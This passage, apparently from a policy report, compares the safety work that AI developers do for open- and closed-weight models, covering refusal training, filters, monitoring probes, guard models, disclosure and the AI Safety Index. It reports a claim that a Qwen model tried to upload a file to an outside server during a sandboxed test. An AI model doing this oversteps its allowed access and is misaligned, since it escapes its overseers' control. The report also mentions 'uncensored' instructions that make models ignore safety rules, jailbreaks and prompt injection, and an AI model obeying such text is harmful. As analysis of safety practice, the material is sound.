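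The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter must address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. They must also write a safety framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office. Mistral could have assessed Large 4 in detail for the regulator without publishing the results, so the lack of a public framework would be weak evidence about how much safety work it did.

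The code's safety chapter covers a model's whole lifecycle, including assessment before it reaches the market and monitoring afterwards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The monitoring part suits closed models better. Mistral can monitor customers who use Large 4 through its own service. For downloaded copies, it has to depend on hosting companies, researchers and news reports, so it needs to do more of its checking before release.

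### Alibaba's change of course on Qwen-Max

Alibaba kept its Max models closed until August 2026, when it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its flagship. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max but kept the weights private. Both models have a core of 2.4 trillion parameters. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, reports that Alibaba promised to open smaller Qwen4 models but had published none by 17 November.

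*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba removed data meant to improve attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training but kept data on defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws. Alibaba also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Alibaba released two flagships of the same size, one open and one closed, only three months apart. If it did more safety work when a release was irreversible, these changes would probably have come with the open model, Qwen3.8-Max. They came with the closed model instead. But between the two releases, pressure on Alibaba had grown and China had proposed its export controls on hacking tools. Alibaba may have been reacting to these events, and might have made the same changes to an open model released in November.

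A developer that removes attack data from a closed model also loses possible sales to security companies. Alibaba limited this loss by keeping the defensive data. Keeping it probably limited the safety gain too, because attackers also have to find a flaw before they can exploit it. Moonshot's similar cuts to its open Kimi K3.1 Pro had only a small effect.

Stan writes that Alibaba's changes followed scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so independent confirmation would be useful. Neither change to Qwen4-Max clearly addresses such behaviour. If Cohere is right, Alibaba can train later models not to do this, but it can't correct the copies of Flash-Next already downloaded.

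#### Why Alibaba closed its top model

Several developers now open their smaller or older models and keep their strongest model closed. This can be a safety measure, but it also protects sales, since other companies can't host that model at a lower price.

Alibaba seems to have kept Qwen4-Max closed more for commercial reasons than for safety. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was already open when Qwen4-Max launched. Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 test of coding agents, against 48.5 for Qwen4-Max. Closing Qwen4-Max therefore did little to keep strong coding agents away from attackers, though the model may be more dangerous in other ways. Alibaba also cut its prices by 25% for new input and 70% for input the system has already stored, which suggests that it was competing for paying customers. It could have had safety reasons as well.

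Alibaba and Mistral do not always keep their top models closed. Alibaba opened its top model in August and closed the next one in November, and Mistral has published its flagship. These companies probably don't judge danger by ability alone, since they treat models of roughly similar strength so differently.

The smaller Qwen4 models will show more about Alibaba's approach. Alibaba says it will train them with the same generation of methods as Qwen4-Max. If it also uses the same filtered data, they will get much of the protection that data provides at little extra cost. The safety training is less certain to carry over, especially if Alibaba relies on distillation, which has often weakened refusals in small Qwen models.

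#### Chinese rules

China's main rules for chatbots probably constrain Alibaba's hosted models more than its downloadable ones. The government's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register the algorithm. The Measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

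Alibaba's own public chat service clearly falls within these rules. For published weights, the duties would probably fall on whoever uses them to run a public chatbot in China, because a file of weights is not ordinarily a service. A user in another country would normally be outside the rules. Alibaba may still do the required safety training before it publishes a model, because it also wants to run that model for the Chinese public. In that case, people who download the model would also get the refusals it was trained to give.

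### Protections on xAI's closed models

xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026 and now also uses the name SpaceXAI. Its newest closed model on general release appears to be Grok 4.7, from September. Grok 4.8 was still in beta testing in late November, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

Developers sometimes release closed flagships, as well as open models, without safety documents. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety document in July 2025, according to Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the launch. xAI had tested whether Grok 4 answered harmful requests, carried out malicious tasks with tools, and followed hidden instructions from attackers. Some of this testing may have preceded the launch, but customers could not check it.

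xAI's later cards describe protections both in the weights and on the server. For the model in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company trained refusals with examples. In its paid interface, it also put a fixed reminder of its safety policy before every conversation and filtered incoming requests. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material among the subjects its filters reject.

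By April 2026 xAI had put more work into the refusal training itself. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company first trained the model on examples that reason about its refusal policy, much like the method OpenAI used for gpt-oss. It then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests to improve the model's judgement of which to refuse. It also had the model generate attacks to train on. If xAI publishes Grok 4.20, the weights will include the effects of this training, unlike the safety reminder and filters for Grok 4 Fast, which are separate from that model's weights.

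A paid service with a filter can answer far fewer harmful requests than a downloaded copy of the same model without one. In a hypothetical example, an xAI model answers 10% of harmful requests, and a filter on the paid service stops four fifths of those. The service then answers 2% of harmful requests, while the downloaded copy still answers 10%.

xAI measured refusals for Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 with the same internal test. This saves money and makes it easier to compare models. But the test consists of single requests, so it can't show whether a model gives in over a longer conversation. A developer that reuses one test for so long also has to take care not to train its models towards it.

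xAI's (2025) safety framework, dated 31 December, covers malicious use and loss of control. It includes measurements of a model's tendency to deceive or flatter people, which xAI thinks could make loss of control more likely. The company also says Grok's public use lets it evaluate the model in real conditions and respond to risks as they appear.

The documents for newer models emphasize usefulness. SpaceXAI states that its Grok 4.5 card is mainly meant to describe the model's capabilities. For Grok 4.6, it reports most results for the version it deployed, which avoids the problem of testing one version and releasing another. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) promises SpaceXAI's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model, so the company presumably had to repeat much of the refusal training.

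### Opening retired models

xAI is known for publishing old flagships once newer ones have replaced them. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes this as a pattern that goes back to Grok-1 in 2024. There is only one clear example of it. When xAI opened Grok-1 in March 2024, it had not yet announced the successor, Grok-1.5. It opened Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after Grok 4 had come out. Elon Musk then promised to open Grok 3 within about six months, according to Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, and repeated the promise in February 2026. The weights do not appear to have followed.

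Releasing a retired model openly has some safety advantages. The developer has had months to see how people misuse it, and attackers may already have stronger open models. They probably did when xAI released Grok 2.5, which Musk called the company's best model of the previous year, because gpt-oss had come out shortly before. This would be even more true of Grok 3 if it were released today, since it dates from February 2025. Waiting therefore lowers a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of models already available, even if the developer does nothing to the model.

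But waiting to publish a model doesn't improve the model's own protections. Its refusal training is as old as the rest of it, and the developer's staff have usually moved on to newer models. The published version may also differ from the one customers used. xAI published Grok-1 as a base model "not fine-tuned for any particular task" (xAI, quoted in Willison, 2024, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*), so it had no refusal training for an attacker to remove.

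It is unclear whether xAI ran new tests on Grok 2.5 before publishing it. New tests would have taken fairly little work, because xAI finished its Grok 4 model card in the same month and could have asked the older model the same questions. Retraining Grok 2.5 to see how harmful it could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would have taken more work.

Meta, by contrast, gave the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 more safety training before publishing it, even though the company had already moved on to Muse Spark 1.3. Developers can therefore do new safety work on an older model if they are willing to. Meta had a stronger reason than xAI to do so, since Muse Spark 1.2 was only about two months old and much closer to the best models than Grok 2.5 had been.

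CSET lists Grok 3 among the models that pose systemic risk under the EU's rules because of the amount of computing used to train them. That amount never falls, so Grok 3 stays in the category even though much newer open models are probably more dangerous. xAI would have to assess and reduce Grok 3's risks even though the model adds little to what attackers already have.

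## Protection after release: monitored services and downloadable guard models

A developer can see little of what people do with downloaded copies of an open model, so its safety work on that model mostly ends with publication. With a closed model, the developer has to keep screening requests, investigating suspicious accounts and fixing the weaknesses that attackers find for as long as people can use the model. The amount of text to screen grows roughly in proportion to traffic, whereas additional downloads of an open model create almost no extra safety work for its developer.

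### The cost of screening requests

Safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A model called Safety Reasoner does this work by judging content against a written policy. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns what the risks are, so 16% is a peak and not a typical share. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant material, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that.

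Google has found a much cheaper way to monitor conversations with Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. They instead trained probes, very small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Gemini already produces this activity when processing a prompt, so the only added cost is running the probe. In tests on hacking requests, the best probes classified about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

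A probe can also be used with a larger model that checks the difficult cases. The system allows requests that score below a lower threshold on the probe, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, this made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes into its Gemini products. But the probes did little to stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts, so Google still needs other defences.

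Anthropic, which keeps its main models closed, has also sharply reduced the computing needed for screening. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a new system with 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead. If that earlier overhead was still 23.7%, screening now adds less than 1%. The new system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so it should annoy few paying customers. If other developers make similar savings, the people who protect a closed model may soon cost more than the computing.

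### Accounts, reports and bounties

Meta lists strict rate limits, identity controls, logging and abuse monitoring among the protections for a hosted model. A rate limit caps how many requests one account can make. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and logs let staff notice a pattern across many requests that look harmless one at a time. Such monitoring helped Meta lower the risk rating of Muse Spark, a closed model.

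OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the main US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, up 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. Abuse may not have risen as much, because several reports can concern the same user or image, and both the number of users and OpenAI's detection may have changed. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same period, or about 63,000 a day, which it could hardly have done without a lot of automation.

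Other cases need more investigation. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks engaged in activities such as scams, hacking and covert political influence, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

Some monitoring protects the business as much as the public. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a campaign to distil the model behind ChatGPT. Copying a closed model threatens its developer's income, so counting all work against such campaigns as safety spending would overstate the investment in safety. The law also requires some of this work. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers moderation on ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but doesn't list any downloadable models.

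Closed services also have continuing bounties for people who find weaknesses. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000 and turned the scheme into a permanent private programme. Meta pays up to $300,000 for flaws in Muse, its personal agent, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. The gpt-oss contest offered $500,000 in prizes but ran only once.

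Much of the safety of Meta's agent, Muse, lies outside the model. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that most of the effort on the project went into making the agent operate more safely. Muse works in an isolated container without access to real passwords. Separate models and classifiers outside the container inspect its requests and responses, and everything it does on the internet passes through a checkpoint it can't override. Someone who builds an agent on Muse Spark Open has to build equivalent protections or go without them.

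It is not known how many people the four main developers employ to review accounts and reports, or how much Microsoft spends to protect its MAI models.

### Guard models for open weights

Developers release some of their safety screening as free, downloadable guard models. Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard both classify prompts and answers. Meta also offers LlamaFirewall, which checks for prompt injection and audits an agent's written reasoning. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own deployments, so publishing it probably takes little extra investment.

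OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes and is an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner. It works in three steps:

1. The deployer (whoever runs the service) supplies a written policy and the content to check, which can be a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation.
2. The model reasons about how the policy applies.
3. It gives a verdict with its reasoning, and the deployer's software decides whether to block the content.

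In Mozilla.ai's version, documented in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model's reply ends with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and change it the next day without retraining the model. A conventional classifier is not given the policy but is trained on thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules means training it again.

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time on OpenAI's internal test and the smaller one 43.6%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because the model had to apply several at once and an answer counted only if every judgement was correct. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on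 each would score about 47%. OpenAI's own Safety Reasoner, which it has not released, did somewhat better, at 52.2%.

Public tests allow a rough comparison with other guard models. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard flags. A perfect score is 100.

| Guard model | Developer | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set |
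|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | OpenAI | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Alibaba | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | Alibaba | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | Google | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | 51.3 | 73.5 |

OpenAI measured its own models, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) provides the other figures, so small differences mean little. Qwen3Guard labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and its loose mode treats it as safe. That choice alone changes its ToxicChat score by 14 points, which suggests that guard models differ partly in what they count as unsafe and not only in what they can recognise.

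Alibaba also makes a version of Qwen3Guard that checks each fragment of text as the main model writes it, so an application can cut off a harmful answer partway through. Most open guards have to wait for the end. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters and averaged 88.1 on English prompts, compared with 90.0 for the 8-billion version. (Both averages use whichever mode did better on each test, which raises them.) A small business could therefore get a decent guard cheaply. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard is as big as gpt-oss-120b, so a deployer who wanted to keep both loaded would probably need a second 80-gigabyte chip. OpenAI acknowledges that its guard can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it.

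OpenAI also kept its own costs down. It trained the guard models without new biological or cybersecurity data, so it applied the worst-case results for gpt-oss to them. It developed them with ROOST, a non-profit for open safety tools that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed with $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The $27 million is one of the few funding figures available for open safety tools, but it is unclear how much each company paid, and the tools also serve ordinary websites that moderate posts.

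### How many deployers use them

Deployers have to install a guard model themselves, and OpenAI lets them decide how, "if at all", to use the model's verdicts. No one seems to have counted how many deployers use guard models. Download counts would be a poor substitute because people also download guard models for research.

The closest evidence comes from *Silent Brothers*, a SentinelLABS report on an internet scan by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. The scan found 175,108 publicly reachable servers running open models through Ollama, free software for using models on one's own machine. These servers had none of the monitoring that commercial platforms provide by default. At least 201 of them (about one in 900) used standard "uncensored" instructions to make the model ignore its safety rules, but the scan could detect such instructions only on servers where they were visible.

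The scan shows that many people run open models without central oversight, but not how many of them use a guard. An application in front of the server could be screening its traffic, and the scan would miss the many businesses that keep their servers off the public internet. SentinelLABS recorded which models each server held, so a similar scan could count the servers that also have Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, though it wouldn't show whether anyone had switched the guard on.

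### What a guard can prevent

A guard model protects users when the deployer chooses to run it, but it does nothing against someone who runs the main model without it.

However, most harm may come through ordinary deployments. A teenager who asks a companion app about self-harm relies on whatever safeguards its maker installed, as does a customer insulted by a badly built assistant. The scan partly supports this view. *Open Source AI Creates Big Security Risks Beyond Tech Guardrails* reports that only about 7.5% of the visible deployments had settings that could help with harms such as fraud or data theft. But that percentage doesn't measure how much harm the servers cause, and the scan would miss any server that a careful criminal kept hidden. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, quoted by Carrier Management (2026), compares the unmonitored capacity to an iceberg that the industry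 isn't properly accounting for.

If the reply is right, adoption matters more than accuracy. Suppose that 90% of harm comes through ordinary deployments, 20% of those deployments have a guard, and the guard stops 70% of the harm in them. Guards would then prevent 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7, or about 13%, of all harm. A perfect guard would raise this only to 18%, while getting 80% of deployers to install the imperfect one would raise it to about 50%. With these invented numbers, a developer would do more good by getting guards switched on by default in popular software than by training a better one.

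This calculation is weak because it treats all harms as equal. One successful biological attack could do more harm than millions of abusive messages, and the well-equipped attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss would never install a guard model. Guard models therefore work well against everyday harm but poorly against the dangers that make irreversible release so worrying.

Some attackers use models that other people run. SentinelLABS warns that criminals can use exposed servers to write spam or phishing messages, leaving the owners to pay for the electricity. A guard might block some of these requests, though requiring a password would be simpler and more effective. Nearly half of the servers advertised models that could use tools, so an intruder might be able to do more than generate text.

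### Open models on monitored servers

When a developer serves its own open model, as Mistral does with Large 4, it can use the same filters, rate limits and bans as for a closed model. It then has running costs too, but also paying customers to cover them. A banned customer can still download the weights, though.

Renting a machine from a cloud company and installing an open model on it gives much less protection. SentinelLABS traced 32% of the exposed servers to the largest cloud companies. These companies can shut a machine down after a complaint, but they wouldn't normally read what a customer's model writes. Another 32% were on home and telecom networks, where often only the owner can switch the server off.

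### Correcting a flaw after release

The developer of an open model can publish corrected weights and post a warning, but it can't force anyone to upgrade. It usually has no complete list of who has copies, so the warning may not reach all of them. Meta promises to update a model's preparedness report after a major incident, which will help deployers who read it.

Ordinary software has the same problem, even though it has better systems for announcing flaws. In February 2026, Ollama fixed a serious bug that let strangers read a server's memory, including other users' conversations. According to NewMaxx (2026), Ollama didn't identify it as a security fix in the release notes, so many operators didn't know they needed it. The security firm Cyera disclosed the bug 69 days later and estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet. Automatic updates would help, but researchers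 had also found flaws in Ollama's Windows updater that could let attackers run their own code.

People also keep old models for a long time. Google released Gemma 3 in 2025, but Gemma 2, from 2024, was the third most common model family in the SentinelLABS scan, which ran for most of 2025. Many users also have altered copies. In the scan, 72% of the formats were 4-bit compressions, so someone would have to compress the corrected weights before those users could switch. Anyone who had fine-tuned the faulty model would have to repeat that work.

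Corrected weights are most useful when the flaw hurts the deployer. A company whose assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails has a strong reason to install the corrected version, and a hosting company can upgrade thousands of customers at once. But if the flaw is that the model gives too much help with weapons, the fix matters most for people who want that help, and they will keep the old version.

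## How much developers publish about the safety of open and closed models

A developer can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so the safety information it publishes at release matters more than it would for a closed model. Businesses and hosting companies need this information to decide whether to run the model and which safeguards to add.

Google and Meta have published more about dangerous abilities in their closed flagship models than in their smaller open models. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss's safety is unusually detailed for an open model. Microsoft has published no structured tests of dangerous abilities for either the open Phi-4-reasoning-vision or the closed MAI-Thinking-1.

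### Open and closed models from the same developer

| Model | Weights | Dangerous abilities with published results | Outside testers named | Form of the safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Open | Three areas | SecureBio; METR reviewed the method | Figures, with OpenAI's closed models alongside |
| Google Gemma 4 | Open | None | None | Comparisons with earlier Gemma models, without rates |
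| Google Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | Four areas and an exploratory fifth | Panoplia Laboratories, for one human study | Figures for some tests, descriptions for others |
| Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning-vision | Open | None | None | Two failure rates |
| Microsoft MAI-Thinking-1 | Closed | None | None; vendors unnamed | Figures, some with rival models alongside |
| Meta Muse Glimmer | Open | One area tested, two inferred | None | Figures, with other open models alongside |
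| Meta Muse Spark Open | Open | Announced only as meeting Meta's thresholds | None in the announcement | Model card; full report promised |
| Meta Muse Spark | Closed | Three areas | Apollo Research | Figures, with rival closed models alongside |

The gap in safety disclosure between open and closed models is widest at Google, though differences in ability probably explain part of it, as they do for Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark. Only Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark are close enough in ability that a difference in disclosure would mainly reflect openness.

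OpenAI released its closed flagship, GPT-5, in the same month as gpt-oss and published a separate system card for each. The gpt-oss card allows a closer comparison because it includes results for o3 and o4-mini, two closed models of roughly similar ability, so readers can see which of their protections gpt-oss matched. The cards for Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer compare those models' safety only with that of other open models, which doesn't show how much protection was lost between each developer's flagship and its open model.

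Developers also differ in how much they disclose about gaps in their testing. OpenAI's card has an appendix of outside recommendations that the company did not adopt. Microsoft states that structured tests of dangerous abilities were out of scope for MAI-Thinking-1. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta warns that it did not evaluate every language in the training data and that its tests could not cover every scenario. The account of safety testing in Google DeepMind's *gemma-4-31B* doesn't mention weapons or hacking tests, even to explain why Google might have left them out.

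### Timing: Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open

Meta launched the closed Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Its launch post described extensive testing and gave some safety results, Fortune reported. Meta published the full report on 28 April.

Meta did the testing before launch. It describes the report as a record of that evaluation and of the evidence behind the launch decision. For example, an outside team of human testers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI product before launch. The 20-day delay was probably spent on writing and review.

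Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October with a model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It appears not to have published that report by 5 December, 51 days after the release. That is already more than two and a half times as long as the wait for the closed model's report.

It would make more sense for Meta to report on the open model first, because it can still restrict a closed model if a late report reveals a serious mistake. The model card for Muse Spark Open helps, but Meta evidently thinks there is more to report.

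Reports on closed models can also be late. xAI's card for the closed Grok 4 appeared more than a month after launch, whereas OpenAI's card for the open gpt-oss has the same date as the release. Meta had a card for Muse Glimmer in the month it released the model, and Meta's framework didn't require a longer report for a model below the frontier.

European law makes a similar distinction. Constantin points out that its exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models. Developers therefore have a legal reason to document a small open model in less detail than a large one.

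### Why page counts mislead

Meta's report on Muse Spark runs to at least 156 pages, about five times the length of the 31-page gpt-oss card. But much of Meta's report isn't about severe danger. Its contents page gives this breakdown:

| Part of the Muse Spark report | Pages |
|---|---|
| Contents, summary, governance and security | 14 |
| Weapons, hacking and loss of control | 56 |
| Jailbreaks, misuse of agents and needless refusals | 23 |
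| Model behaviour, including personality and values | 44 |
| Content safety | 10 |
| Appendices | 9 |

OpenAI devoted about 13 pages of the gpt-oss card to dangerous abilities, or 42% of the document, compared with 36% of Meta's report. These pages include what happened when OpenAI retrained the model to cause harm, a kind of test that isn't listed in the contents of Meta's report. For someone deciding whether to publish weights, these pages may be more useful than a much longer report without such a test.

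The length of a report doesn't track the model's risk either. Meta was more worried about Muse Spark 1.1's hacking ability than about its predecessor's, yet its report on the newer model is about 45 pages shorter, and part of that report covers general abilities such as coding and health. A second report can be shorter because the developer has already explained its methods in the first.

A short report is sometimes sensible. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a version of the closed model that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, and Meta repeated only the tests most relevant to those changes. It could reasonably write a similarly short report for Muse Spark Open, leaving out much of the April material and concentrating on what attackers could do with the weights, since twenty pages on that would be more useful than another 150 on the model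 as released.

A report on a closed model also has to describe the filters and monitoring around it, which makes the report longer but doesn't add tests of the model itself.

Outsiders can do some of the testing on an open model themselves, but closed models can be harder to test. When Meta compared how well models could deceive people through social engineering, closed rivals refused too often, partly because of defences on their developers' servers, so Meta compared Muse Spark with DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 instead.

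A developer can also publish a document instead of doing safety work. Google says in one sentence that Gemma 4 gets the same safety evaluations as Gemini, which could mean a lot of testing or very little. But a lack of published information doesn't prove that no work was done. Microsoft, for example, doesn't say whether an independent red team tested Phi-4-reasoning-vision.

### The AI Safety Index

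Outside organisations have tried to score developers more systematically. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Experts graded the areas they knew, and the indicators had no fixed weights. A company's overall score is the average of its scores across areas.

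| Company | Flagship's weights in June 2026 | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | Closed | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Open | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Closed | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | Closed | 0.65 | D- | D |
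| DeepSeek | Open | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Open | 0.33 | F | D- |

(The institute's own table gives OpenAI an overall C, while its text gives a C+. The score is just below the usual boundary of 2.3.)

The six companies with closed flagships average 1.63, and the three with open flagships average 0.56. Openness doesn't explain the whole difference. xAI has a closed flagship and a failing grade, and the three best-scoring companies had more experience of publishing safety research. The index also can't be used to compare how a company treats its open and closed models, because the risk-assessment grades cover only its current flagship. Google's C+ for risk assessment mostly reflects how it handles Gemini and gives almost no information about Gemma. The institute didn't grade Microsoft.

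Mistral objects that the method penalises open developers. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company argues that its customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models and can add the controls they need. It also argues that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

Mistral is right about some of the indicators. One concerns whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, which nobody can yet do reliably for published weights. But that is one of nine indicators in the current harms area, and two more grade points in that area would have raised Mistral's overall score by only a third of a point to 0.66, which is still an F. Publishing a safety framework or test results doesn't require control over customers. The Future of Life Institute found no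 published framework at either Mistral or Alibaba, although Mistral had signed voluntary safety commitments.

The index is also out of date for several of these companies, because Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 came out after the June cut-off. Mistral let outsiders test Large 4 before publishing the weights, which might improve the company's grade for risk assessment in the next edition.

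Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how openly developers describe their models in general, including their training data. A developer could score high without disclosing much about its models' dangerous abilities.

### Google's training-data summaries

The EU requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a general-purpose model. Google filled in the same template for an open model and a closed one, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

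The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviewed the summary that Google published for its open model Gemma 4. The group gave Google 59.5% for transparency, based on how clear, complete, consistent and correct the answers were, and 53.6% for usefulness, based on how accessible and understandable they were. Both scores are a grade C. The reviewers noted that the summary was almost the same as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model. Google documented the two models about equally, probably because it reused the text.

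Google lost points mostly for vague answers. The template called for a list of large public datasets, but Google replied that they came from sectors such as education, government, law and research. Its section on public data scored 6.9% for transparency and zero for usefulness.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is only eight pages long and came late, dated 31 July, 120 days after Gemma 4 came out. It describes safety filtering tentatively, as a process that "may" involve removing harmful content.

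Even so, those eight pages contain a fact about safety that Google's longer technical report left out. Google states that it used the Gemini 3 family to generate synthetic training data for Gemma 4. The open model therefore did learn partly from closed ones, though Google doesn't say how much of the data they generated or whether it included examples of refusals. Google disclosed its use of Gemini in answer to a specific question, which suggests that regulators can learn more by asking for particular facts than by asking for a longer report.

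### Which counts are informative

Counting risk ratings can exaggerate how much testing took place. Muse Glimmer has three ratings, but only one area has a measured result for that particular model. Counting areas with measured results would more closely reflect the work Meta did.

The number of outside testers also needs careful interpretation. Having an outside tester is a better sign than having none, and naming the tester is better still because others can then ask what access it had. But the AI Safety Index found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. It noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

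Numerical results on shared tests are more informative, partly because readers can use them to make comparisons the developer didn't. Meta used six of the same biology and chemistry tests for Muse Spark in April and Muse Glimmer in August. It also ran them on Google's Gemma and Gemini, so Meta's documents contain a comparison between the two that Google has not published.

| Test (% correct) | Muse Glimmer (open) | Muse Spark (closed) | Gemma 4 31B (open) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) |
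|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 41.5 | 54.4 | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 52.3 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 64.3 |
| VCT (virology) | 37.0 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 88.4 | 85.9 | 90.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 85.6 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 87.3 | 75.8 | 89.9 |

On average, Gemma 4 is about 6 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Muse Glimmer is about 8 points behind Muse Spark. Gemma 4 beats Muse Glimmer on four of the six tests, even though Meta published results of this kind for its open model and Google did not. The difference between Gemma and Google's flagship is fairly small in this field, though Google can still argue that Gemma is weaker.

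These figures are limited because Meta ran the tests months apart and may have used different settings. Refusals could also have lowered the closed models' scores, and Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of this comparison because it refused so often. The tests were all written and involved no laboratory work.

The most useful disclosure for an open model would be test results for the weights without any filters, both as released and after retraining for harmful uses, with the closed flagship's scores on the same tests. Of the open models in the first table, gpt-oss comes closest to this. Anyone with the weights can rerun many of the ordinary tests, so a developer that exaggerates those results risks being caught. The results after retraining are harder to check because OpenAI kept the retrained models private, so another team would have to repeat the training without the company's data or software.

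## Licences and use policies as a cheap substitute for safety work

A developer can test a model and train it to refuse harmful requests, and can also forbid people to misuse it. The ban can go in the licence, which sets the conditions for using and sharing the weights, or in an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Writing a ban takes little effort, so a developer might be tempted to rely on it instead of doing safety work.

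### What a licence can and can't do

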